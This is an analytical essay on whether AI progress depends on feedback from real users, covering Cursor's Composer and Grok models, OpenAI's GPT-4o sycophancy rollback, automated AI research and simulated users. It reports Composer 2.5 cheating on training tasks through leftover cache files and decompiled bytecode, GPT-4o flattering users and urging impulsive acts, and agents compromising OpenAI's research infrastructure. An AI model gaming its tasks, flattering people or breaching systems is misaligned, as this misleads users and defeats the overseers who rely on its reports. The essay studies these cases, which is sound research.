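Composer 2's biggest gain is on Cursor's own benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test made up mostly of bug fixes, it barely improves on Kimi K2.5's self-reported score of 73.0. So simulated practice also partly fits a model to a product. But on Terminal-Bench, the other public test, Composer 2 scores well above Kimi's self-reported 50.8, which is harder to explain as the result of fitting the model to Cursor.

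Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, training should raise the model's average score but leave the score for its best attempt out of several about the same. Cursor tracked both scores on tasks held out of training, and both rose, which is further evidence that the model became more capable. This result also comes from Cursor alone, but the A/B test of real-time training did not include this kind of measurement.

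Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods, none of which requires customers. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent receives a working codebase with many tests and deletes a feature while keeping the rest functional. The model in training then rebuilds the feature, and the tests check whether it has succeeded. One of the new learning methods corrects a single mistake in a long session by inserting a short hint at that point, such as a list of the tools that exist, and training the model to act as it would have with the hint.

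Composer 2.5 also cheated on simulated tasks. In one, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

Users still contributed to these models. Cursor's research team chose the mix of simulated tasks to reflect the most common ways people use the product, and it keeps revising CursorBench as those uses change. The median CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor knew that developers make vague requests for large changes because it had seen them at work. This is the easier form of deployment feedback, in which a company learns what to simulate. It is unclear how much weaker Composer 2 would have been without it.

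### The GPT-4o rollback

Cursor can see whether users keep its edits, but the developer of a general chatbot usually sees only how users react to its answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had become sycophantic, and it believed that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such updates on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

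OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' positive reactions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

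The evidence doesn't isolate the thumbs data as the cause. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later, more careful account describes a combination of changes in which user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither compares the same update with and without the thumbs data.

Still, the A/B test points to a more general problem with testing a model on the same sort of approval that its training rewarded. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass. The expert testers were more useful because they judged by a different standard.

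Users' approval made a poor reward, but watching what users did was the quickest way to find the fault. Two days of ordinary use exposed the sycophancy that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company then began adding checks for it to its launch tests. OpenAI also realised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

### Can researchers clean up the signal?

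Even when users don't rate an answer, their next message often shows what they thought of it. Two studies have tried to learn from this implicit feedback using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also used a second collection, LMSYS. It tested whether a model learns more when training includes what the user wanted, such as a clarification, as well as whether the reaction was good or bad. Including what the user wanted helped on MTBench, a set of short questions that people wrote for testing, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. This is discouraging for using such feedback to improve models on harder work, though a company with better records than these logs might get better results.

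*WildReward* (2026) describes an attempt to build a reward model, a network that learns to score answers and can then act as the grader in reinforcement learning. The researchers sort users' reactions into five levels of satisfaction and treat a reaction as neutral unless there is strong evidence otherwise. They then move some neutral cases into the positive group, because a relevant follow-up question suggests that the user is engaged. This adds about 12,310 examples to the group, an increase of 29%. They also treat some complaints as noise, because people often respond negatively when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they have about 186,000 examples.

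Both corrections involve a judgement that the users didn't supply. A follow-up question might mean that the first answer was interesting, or that it was incomplete. A complaint about a refusal accurately shows what the user wanted, and it is noise only if somebody has decided, on other grounds, that the model was right to refuse. OpenAI's main reward signal had done a similar job before the April update weakened that signal. So training on users' reactions seems to need a separate standard for deciding which ones are useful.

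The conversation logs also lack outcomes, which Greenblatt thinks are the most valuable part. They may record that a user thanked the chatbot for its tax advice, but not how the tax office responded.

### What companies disclose

AI companies more readily disclose that they train on user data than how much they use. In its two statements, OpenAI confirmed that it has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, but it didn't disclose how much weight the ratings had. Jain wrote that most companies other than Cursor trained on fixed datasets or data from paid labellers and gave users a new model only every few months. This fits fairly well with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, which had five major updates in about a year.

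Under the terms they offered in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' conversations unless the consumer opted out, but by default they did not train on business customers' conversations. A company with such terms gets a lot of data about homework and private worries but less about how firms do their work, which is the data sceptics think matters most.

The largest use of customers' sessions that any of these companies has described is in the training of Grok 4.5, which Cursor built with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had finished buying it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers work with codebases, software tools and AI agents. Patel estimates that a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so Cursor's data could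 be a noticeable share of the total.

The announcement doesn't show what the user data added. Cursor also broadened the training to science and office work and used reinforcement learning on difficult new problems, and it gave no scores for a version trained without the user data. According to a footnote, the training set also accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's own codebase. Since CursorBench draws on the company's own work, this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on the test.

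### The case for automatic checking

People who expect an intelligence explosion inside a data centre can point to mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and models have become very strong. On this view, users paid for the progress, but training on their use of the models added little.

There is fairly good evidence that programming models can improve mostly without feedback from real use. Composer 2 and 2.5 made their reported gains mostly through extra pretraining on code and training on simulated tasks. The New Indian Express' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning across hundreds of thousands of software engineering and technical tasks. Cursor's engineers specified a problem and a way to verify the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor claims that some of these environments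 would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* credits the next model's improvement to model-generated data, example solutions rewritten by Grok 4.5, and a wide range of simulated tasks, but not to users' feedback. However, Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5, so it could have inherited whatever the earlier model learned from Cursor sessions.

Cassano also explained that Cursor buys no environments from specialist suppliers because GitHub already holds many codebases. A model can turn each one into a practice environment by installing what it needs to run. GitHub is also a record of programmers' real work, though they did it for their own reasons.

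For mathematics, the argument rests more on the nature of the subject. Dzhulgakov said that the more automatically a company can verify results, the better, because it can then add computing power to get a better model. He named mathematics and code as the best cases. Users would probably add little in mathematics, since few of them could tell whether a difficult proof was correct, and a program can check numerical answers millions of times without them. Most of the improvement in both mathematics and code probably came from automatic checking, but nobody can measure the share without an experiment that removes the user data.

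That doesn't carry over easily to work that a computer can't check. For such work, Dzhulgakov suggested using another model as the judge, simulating more of the product, or finding the result that the company ultimately cares about, which usually exists but is harder to capture. Real use could help most with the last. But while Cursor can often tell within an hour what a programmer thought of an edit, a company whose chatbot advises someone to leave a job will usually never learn how it turned out.

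## Does automated AI research need feedback from outside the laboratory?

A company that trains a model to do AI research can usually find out how the model's advice turned out, because the company does AI research itself. When the model proposes a bad experiment, the company's staff run it and see the result. Davidson argues in his Forethought essay that AI companies therefore have unrestricted access to the setting where they will use the model. They can watch it fail at a research task, work out why, and write better demonstrations, a stricter test or a new practice environment. They also own the records, so they don't need a customer's permission to use them.

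All this can happen before the public sees the model. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's employees had Mythos in February 2026, but the public didn't get it until about June.

Reed treats coding as an exception, partly because AI companies write code with their own models, and the same reasoning seems to apply to much of AI research. But research also involves choosing problems, judging unclear results and deciding which large experiments to run. The exception covers only the parts of this work that produce results a company can learn from.

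### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) says could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

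OpenAI relied on its own measurements. Most of them track activity, which is easier to count than progress. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI did three quarters of the research. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown a great deal too.

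Its figures on supervision are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success rates generally rose between January and July. Yet over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. This may be partly because a decision takes a few sentences while a program takes thousands of lines, but OpenAI also says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

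Later the same month Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

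Mint puts the share of work that Claude led at under 1% in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. Either way, the rise to a quarter took about half a year. It may look steeper than it was, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4, and many tasks may already have been near the top of AL3. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, which can show who did the work but not how much it improved the model.

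Outsiders have had little chance to check such numbers. gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reason to doubt polls like this. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. The reviewers also think Anthropic overlooks the chance that AI will speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. So a score of zero at AL5 isn't very reassuring. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

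Tests of particular research skills are easier to compare over time. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gathered several of them in May 2026. (He is a cofounder of Anthropic.)

| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the output | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
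| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 past machine learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Make the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |

A person would need four to eight hours to make the code in the last row four times faster. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where it has to train a small open model to do better on a given benchmark. As of April, the best systems scored 25–28%, while the versions made by the small models' own developers scored 51%. Newer AI systems may well have narrowed that gap.

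These results required no feedback from customers, which supports the idea that research skill can grow inside a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledges that they don't show how much faster the laboratory works as a result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much.

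One reason is that people still do the slowest parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude now produces so much code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one part of a job takes a share s of the time and can't go any faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most 1/s times as fast. If review originally took a fifth of the time, the company could work at most five times as fast until AI did the reviewing too.

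### Which parts of research a computer can check

Greenblatt thinks that companies can turn a large part of AI research into practice tasks with automatic scores. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he imagined giving a model eight Nvidia H100 AI processors and asking it to train a new model about the size of GPT-2. The score could be the time the new model takes to reach a fixed level of prediction error. Programmers already compete at this in a public contest based on a small program called nanoGPT. A company could set similar tasks with models that generate images or play video games. It could also add short training runs on larger models and a few full-scale experiments.

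He thinks AI research is in some ways better suited to this kind of training than mathematics. A mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is, whereas a researcher trying to halve a model's training time can see when she is halfway there. Improvements in AI research also tend to combine. If one change cuts the cost of training by 20% and another by 10%, the two together will usually cut it by about 28%.

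Patel's main doubt was about ideas whose value takes longer to appear. His example was scaling laws, such as the Chinchilla formula, which made it possible to plan much better large models. A system that had practised only on lowering a small model's loss would have had little reason to look for them. He saw a similar gap in mathematics, where AI had settled specific conjectures but had not, as far as he knew, founded a field like topology.

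Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field by comparison. Anyone can learn what scaling laws are in a short time, which isn't true of the deepest ideas in mathematics. He thinks most progress comes from many small gains, complicated infrastructure and a feel for how an experiment is likely to go. When Patel suggested that the easy ideas might be gone by 2030, Greenblatt said that was possible. Clark has a similar view. He doesn't think AI can invent radically new ideas yet, but he thinks it may not need to, because the field mostly advances by making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

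So the harder skill to teach may be what researchers call taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. gentic.news describes an Anthropic test of one part of it, in which a model and a person each chose the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Models' short-range judgement has improved, but choosing a research programme and sticking with it for a year is a different skill, with very few outcomes to learn from.

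Greenblatt thinks decisions about large experiments are the hardest part of the work to check. A company can afford only a few training runs at the largest scale, and a small run doesn't always predict what will happen in a big one. One example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large and expensive model that people at the company found somewhat disappointing. Greenblatt thinks companies have responded by training smaller models more often, which gives them more attempts but lowers quality somewhat. Patel had heard that subtle bugs ruined several of the big runs. Greenblatt expects finding bugs to be one of the easier skills to teach a model, because a company can plant a bug in a training recipe and score the model on whether it finds the planted bug.

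Methods that work on a small scale do not always work on production models. Clark describes an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction and a safety research problem with a score to improve. The agents' methods beat the one that people at Anthropic had designed, but they have not yet worked on a production model.

GPT-4.5 also shows where outside feedback could enter AI research itself. Patel argued that its developers learned it was disappointing only by trying to use it, or from a test that stood in for use. An AI that designs its own successor will also need to know whether that successor is disappointing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that loss keeps falling as models grow, but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful.

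How serious this is depends on what the company wants from the successor. If it wants a better AI researcher, it can put the new model to work on the company's research and see whether experiments go better. But that won't test whether the model is also good at running a business. Greenblatt suggested testing models on types of task kept out of training and on real assignments that last a few days. Whether simulated tasks could provide the rest of the feedback is a separate question.

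### New techniques and the human record

A laboratory that can check its own research might still run short of data. Davidson isn't worried about the quantity of data, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and because researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. He does expect two other shortages to slow a software intelligence explosion.

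Davidson calls one of them the paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that people wrote. He expects that when AIs first match human researchers, they will still need much more data than people do to learn something new, and will make up for it by working faster, running in large numbers and drawing on this human-written material. When they invent a new network design, training method or programming language, there will be no tutorials for it, so they may understand it less well than they understood human inventions, and may even fall back below human researchers for a while.

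Davidson argues that the next model would learn too slowly to pick up an invention from a few AI-written papers in its training data. The AI would instead have to produce a large and varied collection of examples that show the technique in use. This is possible, but it takes computing power, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from a mixture that includes human writing. A company could avoid the extra computation by sticking to familiar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones, which would also slow it down.

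He also worries about a ceiling on data quality. Until now, developers have improved their data by drawing on what people already know how to do, such as by filtering out bad web pages or paying experts for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Once the data are as good as the best human work, developers can no longer improve them by copying people.

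Developers would then have to make better data than any that exist. They could let a model think for a long time about a problem, train its successor to reach the same answer quickly, and repeat. They could also set tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, as they already do in reinforcement learning. Davidson thinks both methods will work but will be harder than hiring a banker to supply data. He says data in many fields are already close to the ceiling. He finds it plausible that progress in those fields hasn't slowed, in which case the effect of reaching the ceiling is probably small.

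Both problems are shortages of data, but feedback from deployment could do little to fix either. Customers such as hospitals and law firms have no examples of a training method that an AI has just invented. Real-world outcomes could in principle help with the quality ceiling, since they can be better than anything a person would have achieved. But when the task is AI research, the outcomes come from training runs in the laboratory.

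Davidson estimates that these problems would probably at most double the length of the explosion, but this is a judgement rather than the output of a model.

### Does a constant handicap stop acceleration?

Davidson's stronger claim is that the shortages wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the first step from one generation of AI researchers to a much better one takes 12 months, and that each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The steps then take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and however many there are, the total never exceeds

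12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

Now suppose that a shortage of data makes each step take 50% longer, which is the figure Davidson uses to illustrate his point. The first step takes 18 months and the limit is 60, but each step is still 0.7 times as long as the last. A handicap that gets worse has a different effect:

| Effect of the data shortage | First five steps (months) | Limit on the total (months) |
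|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 40 |
| Only the first step takes 1.5 times as long | 18, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 46 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18, 12.6, 8.8, 6.2, 4.3 | 60 |
| The handicap starts at 1.5 and grows 1.2-fold per step | 18, 15.1, 12.7, 10.7, 9.0 | 112.5 |
| The handicap starts at 1.5 and grows 1.5-fold per step | 18, 18.9, 19.8, 20.8, 21.9 | None |

In the last row each step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down. This happens whenever the handicap grows by more than a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, at every step. The fourth row is also a problem for Davidson, because progress accelerates throughout and yet takes 2.8 times as long as it would with plenty of data. A handicap that grows slowly could therefore leave one of his two conclusions true and the other false.

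His essay describes the paradigm tax in two ways. In the summary, the tax recurs at about the same rate because every new technique arrives without a body of human writing about it, as in the third row. In the main text, the tax occurs only once, because AI companies develop learning methods that can master techniques nobody has written about, which is closer to the second row. Progress accelerates in both cases, but the total delay is very different.

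Even a short fixed wait for customers' results in each step would eventually stop the acceleration, as Ord's point about generation time implies. It would therefore matter more than a constant percentage handicap.

The 0.7 is itself an assumption. Researchers often discuss it through a number called r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AIs do all the research, more efficient software also means more AI researchers on the same chips, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last if r is above 1 and later if r is below 1. Davidson mentions that some algorithmic improvements work better with more computing power and data, while the stock of chips hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion. If that halved the rate of progress, it would halve r, so a value of 1.5 would fall to 0.75. He thinks this "could very plausibly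 block" an explosion, but he leaves it out of his conclusion because he counts it as a shortage of computing power, not data.

The evidence on whether the data handicap is constant is indirect, because AI has not yet taken any of these steps without people. The best argument that it is constant is that better AIs are also better at making data and designing tasks, so their ability may keep up with the difficulty. The argument against this is that the tasks that matter will take longer and longer to check. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and found that agents need more human steering as tasks become more complex. If the useful experiments of 2030 take months and cost as much as a frontier training run, each generation of AI will have fewer results to learn from than the one before, whoever writes the training data.

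### Lambert's case that self-improvement is lossy

Lambert accepts that AI now helps to build AI, but he disputes that the process will feed on itself without losing efficiency. He calls the process "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One of his reasons is that agents are good at improving one number, while a good researcher has to make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the work on a model after pretraining, lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. AutoML, software that searched automatically for better network designs and settings, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace the top researchers soon.

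He also expects quickly diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of similar models also tend to suggest similar ideas. He says executives will keep deciding who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth to agents working alone.

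The argument about managing agents is weaker if AIs become the managers, and Clark notes that in products such as Claude Code one agent can already supervise several others. Reuters reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time, though it is unclear from that figure how many of them repeated each other's work. Lambert's argument about who controls the chips has held up better. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

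If Lambert is right that losses grow as a company adds agents and computing power, Davidson's constant handicap is the wrong model. But Lambert doesn't estimate how quickly the losses grow. In the example above, a loss that grew by a fifth per step would badly delay the explosion, but progress would slow down instead of accelerating only if the loss grew by more than two fifths per step.

### Experiments that could help

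Existing estimates of r rely on rough proxies, such as counts of published papers, and fall on both sides of 1, so some researchers have called for controlled experiments. One proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from data. Patel and Han's experiment does this by combining training recipes and datasets from different years. If most of the gain came from better data, past progress would be a poorer guide to what automated researchers could do once they had used up the best human work.

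Greenblatt objects that better datasets are largely the result of better filtering. A researcher could test this by applying 2026 filtering methods to web pages collected in 2019 and training a model on the result. If the model did nearly as well as one trained on 2026 pages, automated researchers could keep improving datasets in this way without new human data.

Another proposal is to randomly assign research teams different computing budgets and count the improvements each team finds. Teams could also test whether a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones. The results would help evaluate Greenblatt's plan to teach research on models the size of GPT-2, but a test at the largest scale would cost as much as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could run one.

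The paradigm tax would take fewer resources to measure. An experimenter could choose a technique published after a model's training data ended, give the model the paper, and compare how well it uses the technique with how well it uses a familiar one of similar difficulty. The gap would be an estimate of the tax. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show how the gap changed.

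## Can simulated tasks replace real ones?

A company that wants its models to be good at something other than AI research can't rely on its own work to give them practice. It could still train them without waiting for customers to use them if it could simulate the other work accurately enough. Simulation alone was enough for board games.

### Learning chess from the rules

AlphaZero started with random moves and had no human games to study. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program looked ahead through possible continuations, using the network's estimates to decide which ones to explore. This search produced a better set of move probabilities, π, than the network's first guess. At the end of the game the rules gave the true result z, which was −1, 0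 or 1. For each position, the training program then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the legal moves. (DeepMind added a small penalty for large weights.) The first part shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the result. The second shrinks as the network learns to prefer immediately the moves that the search had found only by looking ahead. A better network then made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to imitate. According to Transformer, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours this way.

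This worked because a computer can simulate chess exactly. The rules determine what follows from each move and who wins, so a simulated game is a real game. AlphaZero also didn't need to know how people play, because in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent holds up against everyone. Few jobs are like this. A salesperson who practised only on copies of herself might learn what persuades her but not what persuades her customers.

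### Models that set their own problems

Language models can practise in a similar way when a computer can check their answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes programming puzzles and then solves them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output. If the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, the model might have to predict the output for the list 3, 1, 3, find an input that gives 1, 3, or work out the program from example inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the program to check that the puzzle is valid, and later checks the model's answer.

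The model also earns a reward for setting good puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, but a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. A puzzle it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. This pushes the model to set puzzles it can only just solve, which are also the kind of problem that environment builders told Epoch AI they wanted.

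After this training, which used only code puzzles, the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Larger models gained more. Code models that practised on tasks chosen by people gained only 0.65 points on mathematics. This is some of the better evidence that practice in one subject can help with another, but code and mathematics are closely related. "Zero data" describes only the practice stage, because the models had already learned from a great deal of human text. The puzzles may mainly have taught them to use that knowledge more reliably.

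Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used real software instead of puzzles. Their model receives a codebase, plants a bug in it, and removes or weakens the tests that would expose the bug. In a second role, the model receives the broken code and the original tests, and has to repair the code until the tests pass. A failed repair can become the starting point for a new bug. Nobody has to describe the bugs or tell the model how to run the tests.

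The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model that practised on the same codebases with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

The method still needed some human guidance. When the researchers simply asked for bugs, the model came to produce superficial one-line changes that taught it little. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes this loss of variety as one of two common problems in self-training. The other is concept drift, in which a model's mistakes about what is correct build up from round to round. The paper proposes a small amount of human guidance as a remedy.

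Wei and colleagues also think that a model needs real code. They argue that a person who could learn only from a Python interpreter might discover everything about Python but not the experience that programmers have put into real codebases. Their method saves people from writing problems, but it still relies on code that people wrote for their own purposes.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) trained two models from random weights, without any natural data. One writes programs that output strings of bytes, and the other learns to predict the strings. The second model also gets better at predicting natural data, and it improves predictably as the researchers use more computing power. They call this an initial proof of concept. The improvement could still be too slow to be useful, and the programs a model invents won't contain specific facts about the world,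 such as a hospital's admission rules.

### Simulated customers are too easy

Most office work also involves other people, who are harder to simulate than computers. Jackson and colleagues say that any simulated user introduces some error. The simulated user is usually a language model instructed to play the part. Several research groups have compared these simulated users with people, mostly on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. The agent has to follow the company's policies and update its database, and a program then checks whether the final database is correct.

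*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The AI agent serving them succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. Differences in how the customers wrote may explain the gap. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, did so in 1%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people in 15%. A simulated customer might open with her full name, email address and order number, while a person might say only that she needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while many simulated customers politely tried another approach.

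Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a study mostly by researchers at Meta, report a larger gap:

| Who plays the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| People | 63.6% |
| Three leading commercial models | 82.4–84.4% |
| Two small models without special training | 47.6% and 48.7% |
| Models trained specifically to imitate users | Within 10.3 points of the rate with people |

With the commercial models as customers, the agent failed less than half as often as it did with people. But both studies report the same result for people, 63.6%, even though Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the agent and Phan and colleagues say they used GPT-5.5. The later study may have reused the earlier one's human result, in which case part of the larger gap could come from a better agent.

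Errors in simulation can also cancel out in an average. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play both agent and customer in τ-bench's shopping tasks, running each task five times. They then chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated customers was 50% by design. With participants in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and only 39% of the time on those it had solved in 60% of simulated runs.

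The first of these differences partly results from how the researchers chose the tasks, since an agent that fails five times in a row may well succeed on the sixth. The second is harder to explain that way, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the shopping tasks, so chance alone should have raised its results. Still, three tasks per level is a small sample. The simulated customers were also less accurate for some people than for others, with an average error of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

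All these participants were playing a part, and real customers with their own money at stake might behave differently again.

### Practising with simulated people

An inaccurate simulated user could still be good enough to learn from. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on what people had typed in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the final test, 283 participants worked on a piece of writing with two assistants at a time and chose the better answer at each turn.

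The assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the original assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the WildChat model won 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark, a larger, more capable role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger WildChat model did.

The advantage also depended on the kind of work. In creative writing, the assistant that had practised with the WildChat model met 12.9 percentage points more of the benchmark's requirements than the one that had practised with the role-player. In mathematics and coding, the two assistants did not differ significantly. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because those tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends less on dealing with the user.

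These results partly support the sceptics, because using records of real people made the simulated person more useful, while using a more capable model did not. But the records were archived conversations from 2023 and 2024, and training required no live users. The assistant also kept its lead when its simulated partner was built from conversations of a different period with different chatbots. This suggests that a company could give an assistant a lot of practice using a fixed set of records, at least for ordinary conversation. However, the experiment used a very small assistant, and Suh and colleagues warn that a simulated user must stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training.

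Phan and colleagues built a more elaborate simulated user. They trained it on human conversations and on people's own accounts of what they were thinking, and taught it 13 awkward habits, such as gradually changing the requirements. Agents that practised with it scored 29.5 on average across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. Both groups were tested with nine users they hadn't practised with, but all nine were other models. Because models differ from people, this is weaker evidence than Suh and colleagues' results with human participants.

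### Can a laboratory tell whether its model is better?

Practice on simulated tasks also has to be scored, and Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could score it reliably. He imagines that Claude 8 has invented a training method and has to find out whether it makes Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 has only the results of a simulated test, which may measure the wrong things. Reed cites the writer Scott Alexander's idea that the only informative test of the ability to run a restaurant would be to open one.

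Reed's evidence comes from programming. He writes that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He describes the graders as AI, but they are automated tests. The figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). For that study, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to resolve 95 reported issues. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

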